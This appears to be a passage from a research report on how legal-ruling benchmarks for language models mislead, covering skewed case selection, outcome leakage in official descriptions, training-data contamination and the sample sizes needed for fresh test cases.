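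Klerman and Lee conclude that the claim about non-random selection has held up well but the 50 percent prediction has not. Most later models don't produce that figure, and most studies find a different rate. The evidence for selection includes a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files. Only 10 percent of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the claims that didn't involve one.

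Patent appeals fit the model best. An applicant can narrow the claims instead of appealing, and an examiner who reads a strong appeal brief can withdraw the rejection, so either side can drop a case it expects to lose. The remaining appeals should include many close cases.

The model fits immigration appeals less well because the office that denied the petition doesn't bargain. It can reverse itself before the appeal reaches the AAO, which removes some of the strongest cases, but otherwise the petitioner alone decides whether to go on. A petitioner who values the visa at $100,000 and would spend $8,000 on an appeal has reason to try if the chance of winning is above 8 percent, so most such appeals could fail. The AAO turns down most of the appeals it gets, whereas Priest and Klein expected the side with more at stake, here surely the petitioner, to win more than half the time.

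Letter rulings and customs rulings have no opposing party. An importer's decision to request a ruling still depends on doubt and the money at stake, much as in Priest and Klein's model. But a taxpayer who withdraws a request has already heard the answer, so withdrawals remove cases according to their actual outcome. This selection is more direct than the kind Priest and Klein described, which depends on predictions of the outcome.

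### The majority baseline

A model can score high on a skewed archive by always giving the most common answer. The accuracy this achieves is called the *majority baseline*. The AAO dismissed or rejected 83.8 percent of the cases in Afsharrad's collection, so a program that always answered "dismissed" would score about 84 percent. A model that scored 80 percent would do worse than that program, and one that scored 90 percent would make only 38 percent fewer errors.

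Asking about individual criteria helps a little. If a test keeps only the AAO's findings that a criterion was met or not met, always answering "not met" is correct 76 percent of the time. Asking about criteria also avoids a second problem with whole-case outcomes, since the AAO may dismiss a case without reaching the question being tested. Afsharrad found that about a third of the cases filed under the national-interest-waiver code never reach the merits of the waiver and instead concern matters such as the petitioner's basic qualifications or the employer's ability to pay.

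A researcher can also calculate accuracy separately for each outcome and average the results. A program that always dismisses gets every dismissal right and every remand and sustained appeal wrong, so its average over the three outcomes is 33 percent. Selecting equal numbers of each outcome also lowers the baseline but can introduce a different shortcut.

### How balancing created a shortcut

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests rule application partly on AAO cases from 2022 to 2025. The researchers chose those years so that the governing rules would be fairly stable. Of the 6,483 suitable cases they found, 20.1 percent were "accepted", meaning that the appeal succeeded or the case was sent back for another look. They selected 121 accepted and 121 dismissed cases, so always guessing the same outcome would be right 50 percent of the time. However, the two outcomes are not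 balanced within each year.

| Year | Accepted | Dismissed | Correct if guessing by year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2023 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 2024 | 78 | 110 | 110 |
| 2025 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 121 | 121 | 160 |

Someone who knew only the year could get 160 of the 242 right, or 66 percent, including 50 of the 54 from outside 2024. A model may not need to see the decision date, because a filing date in the facts or a recently issued policy in the legal section can indicate the year.

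A model not trained on these questions has no reason to associate 2025 with acceptance, but the risk is greater for a model trained on part of the dataset. Dou and colleagues reserved 28 difficult cases for evaluation. Of the other 214, all 37 from 2023 and 2025 were accepted, and 107 of the 177 from 2024 were dismissed. A model trained on those 214 could learn to dismiss anything from 2024. This shortcut would lower its score on the difficult cases, where 8 of the 11 from 2024 were accepted, but raise its score on the full set.

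The remedy is to balance the outcomes within each year. The original pool contained about 5,180 dismissals, so the researchers could probably have found 24 from 2025. They would also need to check other features that might predict the outcome, such as the visa category.

### Whether hard cases are a fault

A surplus of hard cases is useful for comparing models. Dou and colleagues consider their difficult subset the most valuable part of the test, because the leading models do so well on many older tests that an average over thousands of questions can hide the differences between them. The patent researchers used similar reasoning when they chose 100 appeals, 54 of which the board had reversed at least in part. They were studying disagreement between examiners, and a random sample might have contained too little of it. People also most want help with hard cases, since few importers would pay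 for advice about a product with an obvious code.

An agency that wants to know how many mistakes a tool will make next year needs to test it on ordinary cases, in the proportions in which they occur. A model that fails on half of the doubtful products may still classify nearly all the routine ones correctly. A model might also handle a subtle dispute about essential character correctly but misread a quantity on a simple invoice. No ruling archive would reveal that mistake, because nobody asks CBP to rule on simple invoices.

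So the skew toward hard cases is useful in a test that ranks models but a problem in one that predicts error rates. The cases also vary in difficulty, because people ask for rulings when they have something to gain, and they can have a lot at stake in a case that is easy to decide. Many companies want an official letter before a billion-dollar spin-off even if their lawyers are confident of the answer, and many immigration appeals may be hopeless but still worth the fee to the applicant.

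### What a score can be generalised to

A score on a random sample of rulings applies to future cases that arrive in the same way. For CROSS, those are products that someone asks CBP to rule on. For Afsharrad's collection, they are appeals against denials in two visa categories, and for letter rulings, they are requests that the taxpayer pursues until a letter is issued. To draw conclusions about all imports, petitions or planned transactions, a researcher has to adjust for how these cases differ from the rest or collect other cases.

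The usual adjustment is *reweighting*. The researcher divides the test cases into groups, measures accuracy in each, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the target population. For example, a model might get 70 percent of the textile cases and 90 percent of the machinery cases right on a customs test that is 60 percent textiles and 40 percent machinery. Its raw score is 78 percent. For an importer who brings in 20 percent textiles and 80 percent machinery, the reweighted score is 86 percent.

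Reweighting can also undo deliberate balancing. If a model is right on 80 percent of accepted cases and 80 percent of dismissed ones, 80 percent of its "accepted" answers will be correct on a balanced test. In the pool from which Dou and colleagues drew their cases, where only a fifth were accepted, it would correctly accept about 161 of every 1,000 cases and wrongly accept about 160. About half of its "accepted" answers would be wrong, though its overall accuracy would still be 80 percent.

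Reweighting works only if the cases within each group resemble those in the target population. Most textiles in CROSS are ones somebody was unsure about, and changing their weight doesn't make them routine. Reweighting also can't supply a missing group, such as approved visa petitions, withdrawn tax requests or products under codes CBP has never ruled on. Heavily weighting a group with only a handful of cases makes the score unreliable, because one or two answers can change it by several points.

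The researcher needs new labels for those gaps. CBP could draw 200 products at random from ordinary import declarations and have its specialists classify them as if the importers had requested rulings. CBP allows roughly $3,900 of staff time per ruling, so this would cost about $780,000, and probably less, since many of the products would be easy to classify.

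## How test questions give away their answers

A CBP official writes the product description in a CROSS ruling after choosing the code, whereas the importer writes the description in an ordinary import declaration. A test builder who copies the official's description into a question may also copy part of the answer.

*Answer leakage* is information in a test question that reveals the official outcome. It differs from *contamination*, in which the model gets the ruling or its outcome from somewhere else, such as its training data or a web search during the test. A question based on a ruling that CBP published this morning can still leak the answer to any model that takes the test, even though no model can have memorised the ruling. Wording a question neutrally doesn't stop a model from recalling a ruling it has memorised.

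Suppose a quarter of the questions in a test give away their answers. A model that gets all of those and half of the others right scores 62.5 percent, although it can classify only half of the products from a neutral description.

### Facts written after the decision

An official who writes up a decision keeps the facts that mattered and drops most of the rest. The official also tends to describe the facts in the rule's own words, because the next step is to show that the rule covers them. Courts do the same. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judgment may contain facts that the judge selected and presented in light of the outcome.

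Here is an invented example. An importer writes to CBP:

> This cast-iron owl is 6 inches high, weighs 2 lb and comes in a black or rust finish. It is open and hollow at the back. Customers put a tea light, their keys or a small cactus in it. Garden centres and gift shops sell it for $14.

Two headings could apply. Heading 8306 includes statuettes and other ornaments of base metal, and heading 9405 covers lamps and other lighting, including candle holders. CBP chooses 8306, and its ruling describes the product like this:

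> The article is a decorative statuette of an owl, made of base metal. Although it can hold a small candle, its primary purpose is ornamental.

"Statuette" and "base metal" come straight from heading 8306, so someone with no classification experience could find the heading by searching the tariff for those words. The word "although" shows which argument CBP rejected. The description leaves out the keys, the cactus and the garden centres, which were the only evidence of how people use the owl. If CBP had chosen heading 9405, it might have described the owl as "a cast-iron candle holder in the form of an owl", which is also true.

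A test builder can easily replace "statuette" with "figure". The statement about the owl's primary purpose is harder to replace, because it both describes the product and answers the legal question. If the question used the importer's description instead, the model would have to work out the purpose. Similarly, a question that described the foot warmers as "worn on or about the person" would repeat the words of the note that excludes them from Chapter 85.

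### Identifying an outcome and forecasting one

Researchers have disagreed about which studies of court decisions count as prediction. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) distinguishes three tasks. In *outcome identification*, a system finds the verdict in a judgment that states it. In *outcome categorisation*, the researcher removes the stated verdict, but the system still works from text that the court wrote after deciding. In *outcome forecasting*, the system uses only material that existed before the decision.

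Watson and colleagues report that Medvedeva and McBride made a related criticism in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), arguing that relatively few studies in the field predict future judgments in the strict sense. A litigant who wants a forecast has no judgment yet to give the system, so a high score for identifying outcomes in finished judgments is of little use to them.

In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) defended the word "prediction" for their work on the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They had removed explicit information about outcomes and kept only the facts and claims. But these were the judges' summaries of what the two sides had said, so the task is categorisation under the three-way distinction.

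A test of rule application is meant to show whether a model can get from the facts to the answer. It needs the same limit on the model's input, even though it need not involve the future. If the question includes the official's view of which facts matter, the official has already done part of the work that the test is supposed to measure.

### Customs questions written with the code in view

To build ATLAS, Yuvraj and Devarakonda gave each CROSS ruling to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. Their prompt contained the correct code and the ruling's title, summary and full text. It requested a single response containing the product description that a user would have started with, reasoning to justify the code, and the code itself. GPT-4o-mini therefore had the answer and CBP's explanation when it wrote each question, and the prompt had no instruction to keep either out of the description.

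The researchers used this method for both the 200 test questions and the 18,254 examples on which they trained their own model. If GPT-4o-mini often reused words from the correct heading, their model could have learned that pattern from thousands of examples. The general-purpose models they compared it with were not trained on these examples. Some of their model's lead on this test may therefore come from training on GPT-4o-mini's descriptions rather than from a better ability to apply the tariff.

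*Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (Judy, 2024) compared four classification tools, including one from Tarifflo, Judy's own company. Judy drew 100 rulings at random from 215,474 and used GPT-4o to extract the products from their full text. This gave 103 items because some rulings covered more than one product. Each item had a name, an official code and a "comprehensive description" of its materials, use, measurements and any other specifications "pertinent to classification".

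The tools received only the name and the description, but GPT-4o took the details from rulings in which CBP had already decided what was pertinent. An importer filling in a form doesn't know whether the owl's weight, its finish or the hole in its back affects its classification. Judy wrote that the tools had no "additional contextual hints" and that this simulated real-world conditions. However, a description that contains every relevant detail and little else makes the problem easier, even if it shares no words with the correct heading.

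Neither paper reports a check for leaks.

### Removing the decision from an appeal

Appeal decisions need more editing because they mix the facts with the reasons for the outcome. For PILOT-Bench, Jang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the sentences by role so that they could withhold the board's opinion.

This removes the board's conclusions as long as the sorting is right, but Jang and colleagues acknowledge that no human validated the sorting. Some sentences don't fit a single role. For example, "The applicant argues that nobody would combine these two devices, but offers no evidence" contains both the applicant's argument and the board's judgment of it. If Gemini files that sentence under the applicant's arguments, the question reveals what the board thought.

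Even with perfect sorting, the test would still use the board's version of the arguments. If the board reverses the examiner because it accepts one argument, it may have no reason to discuss the others. An appeal that appears to have a single, clearly stated argument could therefore be a sign of a reversal.

Dou and colleagues took more precautions with the AAO cases in DeonticBench. They kept each decision's section on the law almost word for word. The facts were scattered through the AAO's analysis, so they had GPT-5-mini write a narrative of the petitioner's facts and reasons for appealing, with instructions to leave out the AAO's reasoning and conclusion. A human reviewer then read only the narrative, with instructions to exclude the case if it revealed how the AAO had applied the law, any of its intermediate findings or its ruling.

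A second review still found leaks and some cut-off text. The researchers regenerated the narratives and rewrote some of them so they would not "explicitly disclose" the outcome, a standard that still allows implicit clues. They concede the line between fact and analysis depends partly on their own instructions, and they recommend a stricter standard with several reviewers.

Editing can also remove information the model needs. In an example from Dou and colleagues, a guarantor had posted a bond to ensure that a foreign national would appear when the immigration authorities asked. The foreign national did not appear, and the authorities declared the bond breached. On appeal, the guarantor argued that the notice that began the immigration case was defective because it gave no time or place for the hearing.

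The correct answer is "dismissed", and the reference solution depends on the point that a defective notice does not excuse failing to produce the person. The excerpt of the law printed with the example lists general factors, such as good faith and the extent of the violation, but not this point. If the AAO explained it only in its analysis, the researchers removed it along with the outcome, and a model would have to know it already or work it out.

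Afsharrad built ImmigrationReason as a general research dataset, so anyone building a test from it has to decide what to hide. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted a structured record from each decision twice, once from the PDF and once from a cleaned-up transcript. The two versions differed on at least one important field in 3,401 cases, and a stronger model, Opus 4.7, resolved the disagreements. Immigration specialists then compared 500 records with the original decisions and found no errors.

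These checks show that the records match the decisions, but an accurate record can still give away the answer. For example, the dataset's summary of the petitioner's arguments comes from the AAO's decision, so it probably keeps the AAO's emphasis.

Afsharrad also warns about a much simpler leak. Modern AAO decisions announce the outcome in the opening paragraph, before any legal analysis, so a model given the full text can read the answer there. Afsharrad advises test builders to remove the announcement, but they would also have to remove the AAO's conclusions on each criterion and the order at the end.

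### How much a few phrases can reveal

Watson and colleagues measured leakage in the employment tribunal summaries that Xie and colleagues had developed. A language model had written the summaries and been told to leave out the outcome. Watson's team took 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, since one worker may claim both unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. They set aside 1,128 claims for testing. Law PhD students specialising in employment law looked for language that revealed the outcome, and at least one of two reviewers found some in 289 of the test claims, or 25.6 percent.

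The researchers then trained a simple classifier that used only three-word phrases, and no legal rules, to predict whether the worker had won, lost or received some other outcome. They had another language model, DeepSeek, review the 5,000 most common phrases, and it marked 200 as giveaways, such as "claimant failed to". The table shows the classifier's macro-F1 scores with and without these giveaways. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to each kind of outcome.

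| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |
| All in training, giveaways removed from the test | 60.9 |
| Giveaways removed before training | 61.6 |

Always answering "lost" would score about 22 on the mix of outcomes in the full collection. Legal experts who had the same summaries and claim descriptions scored about 51, lower than a program that used only the 200 phrases.

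Yet removing those phrases before training lowered the classifier's score by less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that the summaries contain useful legal information as well as leaks. That is plausible, but the classifier may also have found leaks that DeepSeek missed. The researchers removed only the three-word phrases on DeepSeek's list, and the summaries could reveal an outcome in many other ways.

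The list also has some doubtful entries. The classifier treated "unauthorised deduction from" as a sign that the worker had won, but this phrase is part of the usual name for a claim over unpaid wages, and workers may win those claims more often. A law professor and a PhD candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 73 percent, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53 percent.

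So the experiment doesn't show how many points leakage added, but it does show that telling a language model to omit the outcome fails to prevent leaks. It also gives good evidence that classifiers exploit them. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the claims reviewers had flagged than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise a phrase like "judgment for claimant".

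### Finding the leaks

A test builder can check for leaks by training a similar classifier on the facts without the rules and seeing whether it beats the majority baseline. The classifier has to be a simple program, because a large language model has already been trained on a good deal of law and could use it to answer correctly without a leak.

A high score may mean that the descriptions give away the answers, but it doesn't prove it, because facts should predict outcomes. A classifier that learns to put leather handbags in Chapter 42, for example, has found a real pattern in the tariff. The builder therefore has to check which phrases the classifier relies on. If the importers' original descriptions are available for some of the products, the builder can also run the classifier on both those and CBP's descriptions. A higher score on CBP's would suggest that its wording or choice of details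 gives away the answer.

The classifier takes little compute to run but needs many examples. ATLAS has more than 18,000, which is plenty, but the 242 immigration cases in DeonticBench are probably too few. For customs tests, the builder can also count how many distinctive words each description shares with the correct heading and with its closest rivals. This count would easily flag the official description of the owl.

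People can catch hints that a word count would miss, such as the "although" in that description. The reviewers should not know the outcome, because someone who does will read signs of it into the question. They could also guess the outcome before marking any hints, since a reviewer who keeps guessing correctly may be picking up clues without noticing them. If two specialists each spend five minutes per question on 1,000 questions, the review takes about 167 person-hours, and someone still has to settle their disagreements and rewrite the faulty questions.

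### Using the original documents

The most direct remedy is to build the question from what the agency received, which is the importer's letter in customs cases and the petition and appeal brief in immigration cases. These documents are often hard to get. CROSS publishes CBP's rulings but not the letters that prompted them, and Watson and colleagues found that the forms in which workers and employers set out their cases are largely closed to researchers.

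The original documents may also be incomplete. If CBP examined a sample of the owl and found that the hollow was too shallow for a candle, the importer's letter would lack the fact that decided the case. In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues replaced text from European Court of Human Rights judgments with documents from before the judgments, and their systems' scores fell. Watson and colleagues note that the drop may reflect missing information as well as the removal of leaks.

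Original documents are also worded differently from rulings. Branting, Balhana and colleagues pointed out in *Judges Are from Mars, Pro Se Litigants* that earlier systems had learned to predict decisions from judges' statements of the facts, while people without lawyers have to describe the facts themselves. Researchers had few collections of such descriptions to test the systems on. The same difference arises with a customs tool when its users are importers who have never read the tariff.

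This remedy suits patent files best, because the applicant writes the application before an examiner sees it and the patent office preserves it as filed. The two sides' appeal documents also predate the board's decision, so a test builder could use them instead of the board's summary. For tests based on the original application, Jang and colleagues mention HUPD, a dataset that links patent filings from 2004–2018 with other records and includes a task on predicting the office's decision.

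For a question about the board's decision, the builder still has to use the claims (the numbered statements of what a patent covers) as they stood at the time of the appeal. A granted patent shows that the applicant eventually succeeded, and its claims are the ones the examiner finally allowed. The application as filed avoids that leak, but applicants often amend their claims before they appeal.

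Original documents also make the questions longer. When Jang and colleagues added the text of the claims to the two sides' arguments, the average question grew from about 2,000 to 4,900 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the longest reached almost 21,000. Full briefs would probably add more.

The earlier inventions that the examiner cited can also give away the answer. An examiner searches a vast number of documents and may cite only two against an application. If the question supplies just those two, it reveals which documents the examiner thought mattered, and the model doesn't need to search for them. The test builder can make this less obvious by adding similar documents that the examiner did not cite, but a specialist would have to check that none of them would also justify a rejection.

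## Whether a model has already seen the ruling

A model that classifies the electric foot warmers correctly may have applied the tariff, or it may have reproduced CBP's July 2026 ruling from its training data. If it reproduced the ruling, its answer is little evidence of how it would classify a new product.

*Contamination*, a model's exposure to a ruling or its outcome before or during a test, can happen in several ways.

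### How the answer reaches the model

The simplest way a model could have seen a ruling is in its training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and ruling archives are public, free and carefully written. A model trained on a ruling may link the product to its code without applying any rule.

Developers could leave every page of CROSS out of the training data and still include the answers, because other people write about rulings. The law firm bulletin on the foot warmers gives their description, the competing headings, CBP's reasoning and the final code. The dispute over Mead's day planners produced several court opinions, each discussing the codes at length.

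An earlier ruling on a nearly identical product can also supply the answer. If another importer asks CBP about foot warmers with three temperature settings instead of four, a model that has memorized the July ruling can classify them with little reasoning. Renewals of expired EU tariff decisions create the same problem. So do the immigration motions to reopen or reconsider in Afsharrad's collection, in which a petitioner asks the AAO to review a case it has already decided.

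Finally, a model with a search tool can find the ruling during the test. CROSS is a search engine for rulings, and a customs specialist would use it too.

Contamination can also lower a score. A model that had memorised the 1994 ruling on Mead's planners would call them bound diaries, a classification the courts rejected in 2002.

### How exposed the old archives are

Researchers were already collecting letter rulings in bulk by 2020. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) describes a collection of tax documents containing 147 million tokens, half from court cases and half from letter rulings and unpublished Tax Court cases. The researchers used it to train word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it.

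Word vectors can't reproduce a ruling, and the researchers trained their more powerful model, Legal BERT, on court cases instead. So this collection doesn't prove that any current model has memorised letter rulings. But three academics downloaded and cleaned the letters in 2020, so any AI company could have done the same since.

Models are more likely to have already seen the rulings in the ATLAS customs test. Yuvraj and Devarakonda put the whole dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, so anyone who trains a model on all of it also trains it on the test questions. They also drew the test rulings at random rather than by date, so many are probably older than the training cutoffs of the models they tested.

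The random split also creates a problem for the model they trained themselves. If CBP issued five rulings on very similar handbags and one was in the test set, each of the other four had about a 97 percent chance of being in the training set. A split by date would still have left some older handbag rulings in the training set, but it would at least have resembled real use, where a tool can learn only from past rulings.

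Yang and colleagues did not use public customs rulings in HSCodeComp because of this "data leakage". But they then released the dataset, so newer models may have trained on its answers too.

Afsharrad proposes using the immigration dataset both to test models and to train them. These uses conflict unless everyone agrees on which cases to keep out of training. Afsharrad also plans to add new decisions every year, which would give test builders cases that older models have not seen.

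### Measuring exposure with a quiz

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour what it was trained on. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) did this for SARA, a set of tax questions that Holzenberger and colleagues wrote by hand and published in 2020. SARA contains simplified sections of the US tax code, 276 yes-or-no questions about invented taxpayers, and 100 questions about how much tax someone owes.

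The researchers tested whether models could recognise the original wording. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 paraphrase each SARA item four times, then asked the tested model which version was the original. In the first round, all four versions were paraphrases and the correct answer was a fifth option, "none of the above". This showed which positions the model favoured when the original was absent. In the second round, they put the original in a position the model tended to avoid. If the model now chose that position, it had probably recognised the text.

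They adjusted the result for guessing with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model picks the position when the original is present, and pₑ is how often it picks the same position when the original is absent. If a model picks option C 10 percent of the time in the first round and 91 percent in the second, κ is 0.81 / 0.90, or 90 percent. The researchers repeated this for each position the model avoided and reported the lowest and highest results.

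The table compares four models' exposure with their accuracy when they answered the SARA questions directly.

| Model | Exposure (κ) | Yes-or-no questions | Tax owed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 94.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8–82.0% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| o4-mini | 56.6–64.0% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 85.7% | 41.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest exposure in the quiz of the 13 model configurations and the best score on the yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 was near the bottom on both. Kordjamshidi and colleagues found a strong association between exposure and accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, and a weaker one between exposure and accuracy on the tax calculations.

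This association doesn't prove that exposure raised the scores, as Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini 3 Pro is newer and more capable than GPT-4.1, and would probably do better even on tax questions absent from both models' training text. Newer models also tend to have more training text, which is more likely to include SARA. They can therefore have both better reasoning and greater exposure without one causing the other. The pattern also isn't consistent, since o4-mini had less exposure than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored higher on the yes-or-no questions.

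The quiz may also overstate exposure. People wrote the originals and a language model wrote the alternatives, so a capable model might pick the original because it sounds more natural. The adjustment for position doesn't correct for this. A researcher could check by giving the model the same kind of quiz on text written after its training cutoff. If the model still picked the originals more often than chance, it would be responding to style rather than memory.

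### Changing the numbers

A stronger test is to change the facts so that a remembered answer is no longer correct. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed amounts in the taxpayers' cases by up to 30 percent, changed numbers in the tax rules, or did both. SARA comes with a hand-written computer program that applies its rules, so they could calculate the new answers exactly.

On the 100 yes-or-no questions that involve arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99 percent with the original numbers, 86 percent with changed cases, 84 percent with changed rules and 75 percent with both changed. GPT-4.1 scored 80, 82, 81 and 84 percent, in the same order. Gemini led by 19 points with the original numbers but trailed by 9 when both the cases and the rules were changed.

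This is better evidence of inflation than the correlation, because each model is compared with itself. But the altered questions may also have been harder. In the versions with changed cases, the researchers made false statements by moving the correct tax up or down by only 1 to 5 percent, so a model that accepts a close figure will get them wrong. The open-ended tax calculations avoid that problem, and they gave a different result. With both kinds of change, GPT-4.1, the less exposed model, lost slightly more, falling from 42 to 32 percent while Gemini fell from 81 to 73. With about 100 questions, drops of that size could easily be chance.

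The researchers also reworded questions that needed no arithmetic. Both models scored 3 points lower, which suggests that they did not depend on the exact wording. But a model that had memorized the substance of a question would still answer correctly, because the answer had not changed.

These results show that models can recognise a public tax test and that their scores on part of it fall when the numbers change, but they don't measure exposure to letter rulings. Ruling archives also lack a program that can recalculate the answers. If a researcher replaced the foot warmers' fabric pocket with a rigid plastic tray, someone at CBP would have to decide the new case.

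### Using rulings the model cannot have read

Archives have an advantage over a fixed test because agencies keep adding cases. Tax Controversy 360's *IRS roundup* (2026) notes that the IRS releases a new list of letter rulings and similar documents every week. Once a model comes out, a researcher can test it on rulings issued after its training ended.

The relevant date is when the outcome became public, which may be before the final ruling because CBP normally publishes a proposal to change an existing classification for comment first. Companies also keep adjusting models after the main training run, sometimes with newer text. It is therefore safer to use rulings whose outcomes became public a few months or more after the model's stated cutoff, and to record the exact model version tested.

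The researcher then needs to find new rulings that nearly duplicate older ones. Software can compare each new description with the whole archive and list the closest matches, and a specialist can judge whether the older ruling effectively settles the new case. Comparing codes alone is too crude, because thousands of different products can share a code. Yang and colleagues removed products that had the same marketplace category and ten-digit code as one already in their test. This made the test more varied but did not check for older rulings on the same product.

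A customs specialist is supposed to follow earlier rulings, and much of the job may consist of recognising that a new product is like an old one. Removing every near-duplicate would leave out much of this work and make the remaining test cases unusually novel. Reporting results separately for near-duplicates and other cases keeps this work in the test, and lets an importer see how well a tool uses precedents and how well it performs without them.

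A test that blocks searches shows what a model can do with the rules in the question and whatever it remembers. But a real customs tool would have access to the tariff and past rulings, so a fairer test might let the model search a copy of the archive as it stood the day before the ruling. If the model searches the live web, the researcher should keep a log and discard any question for which the model opened the ruling or an article about it.

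Searching can improve a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't look up the answer. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 an agent framework with web search and other tools, its accuracy on full ten-digit codes rose by nearly 14 points. Their experts had found hardly any CROSS rulings on similar products, so most of the gain probably came from better access to the tariff or a better working method.

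### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A researcher can also test the same model on rulings issued before and after its training cutoff. Some programming tests already include such a check. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 contest problems for *InteractBench*, and they plan to refresh them twice a year and compare results over time to look for contamination.

If a model gets 80 percent of the older rulings right and 70 percent of the newer ones, contamination is one explanation. But the agency may have changed its rules in between, so a model using the old rules would give answers that were once correct. The newer cases may also be harder. For instance, a new tariff could lead importers to ask about products whose classification hadn't mattered before.

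An older model can help separate these explanations. Suppose its training ended before either group of rulings appeared, and its score falls from 65 to 59 percent. It cannot have memorised any of the rulings, so its 6-point drop must come from something else, such as harder cases or changed rules. If those affect both models equally, they account for 6 points of the newer model's 10-point drop, which leaves 4 points that contamination might explain.

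That assumption can fail if the rules changed just after the older model's cutoff, because the change could hurt the older model on both groups while the newer model had time to learn it. Supplying the current rules with every question reduces this risk. Matching the groups also helps, for example by comparing textile rulings with textile rulings and dismissed appeals with dismissed appeals.

### How many new rulings a test needs

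A model's score on a sample of rulings varies by chance, depending on which rulings happen to be in it. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of rulings. About 95 percent of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, and researchers usually call this distance the margin of error. To find the sample size for a margin m, the formula becomes

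n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The variation is greatest when p is 0.5, so a cautious researcher uses that value. A margin of 3 percentage points then requires about 1,070 rulings, and a margin of 5 points requires about 385. A test with 200 rulings, like ATLAS, has a margin of almost 7 points. Accuracy near either extreme requires fewer rulings. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, 385 rulings give a margin of 3 points.

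How long a researcher has to wait depends on the archive. CBP's yearly estimates of ruling requests and appeals work out to a combined total of about 330 a month. Afsharrad's collection has 6,324 AAO decisions in the two visa categories from 2017 to March 2026, or about 57 a month. Jang and colleagues' 25,000 patent appeal decisions cover 16 years, an average of 130 a month.

Patent examiners produce far more, about 40,000 first office actions a month if they keep pace with new applications. The USPTO received about 475,000 applications in fiscal year 2025, according to its director (Squires, 2026), and announced in April that examiners were issuing first actions faster than new applications arrived (USPTO, 2026).

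| Source of new cases | Cases a month | Wait for 385 | Wait for 1,070 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First patent office actions | 40,000 | under a day | under a day |
| CROSS, if CBP publishes a ruling for every request | 330 | 1.2 months | 3.2 months |
| CROSS, if it publishes a ruling for half | 165 | 2.3 months | 6.5 months |
| Patent appeals | 130 | 3 months | 8.2 months |
| AAO appeals, two visa categories | 57 | 6.8 months | 18.8 months |

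These waits assume that every case is usable. If a fifth of the new customs rulings are near-duplicates, the wait grows by a quarter. The wait starts again whenever a company releases a model with a later cutoff, so a researcher who spends 19 months collecting immigration appeals may end up with a precise score for a model that few people still use.

Asking about individual criteria gives more questions per appeal. The AAO decided about 2.7 criteria per case in Afsharrad's collection, so 57 cases yield roughly 155 findings. But findings about the same petitioner are related. A weak record tends to fail on several criteria, and an error about the petitioner's field may make a model's answers wrong on all of them. If the correlation between a model's errors within a case were 0.3, the 155 findings would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

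Collecting enough cases with rare outcomes takes even longer. The AAO sustains 5.4 percent of appeals, so a sample of 385 would contain about 21 of them. The margin of error for a model's accuracy on those sustained appeals could be as large as 21 percentage points.

Measuring a drop in accuracy at the training cutoff requires a sample of rulings from each side of it, but old rulings are plentiful. With 5,000 rulings from before the cutoff, about 415 newer ones are enough to measure the difference to within 5 percentage points. If the two groups were the same size, each would need about 770 rulings.

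### When officials use AI

Agencies now use AI in their own work. If an official adopts a model's suggestion in a new ruling, the label is partly a model's output, a drawback that old rulings don't have.

Suppose CBP specialists adopted an AI tool's code without independent thought in 20 percent of rulings, and a researcher then tested the same tool on all the rulings. If the tool matched 70 percent of the codes specialists chose on their own, it would score 76 percent overall, because it would also match every code it had supplied. If it were wrong about 30 percent of the products in the adopted group, its mistakes would be the official answers in 6 percent of all the rulings.

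The USPTO has given the clearest account of how its staff may use AI. *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), a summary by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, reports that officials said at a public webinar in April 2026 that patent examiners were not allowed to use generative AI for official examination. Supervisors had been trying out an approved tool since the summer of 2025. The office planned small pilots over the following year in which AI would summarise inventions, interpret claims and match them to earlier documents. Examiners would remain the authors and final decision-makers.

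Slides from a USPTO public session describe a larger ambition: using AI to create a complete office action from an examiner's notes on the law and the earlier inventions. In October 2026, Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, argued that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

Examiners already use AI to search. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), they have had a tool since at least 2022 that finds similar patent documents. The tool can affect which earlier inventions an examiner finds, and so whether the application gets rejected, even if the examiner writes every word of the decision. If a test question supplies the documents the examiner cited, AI may also have helped to select the question's facts.

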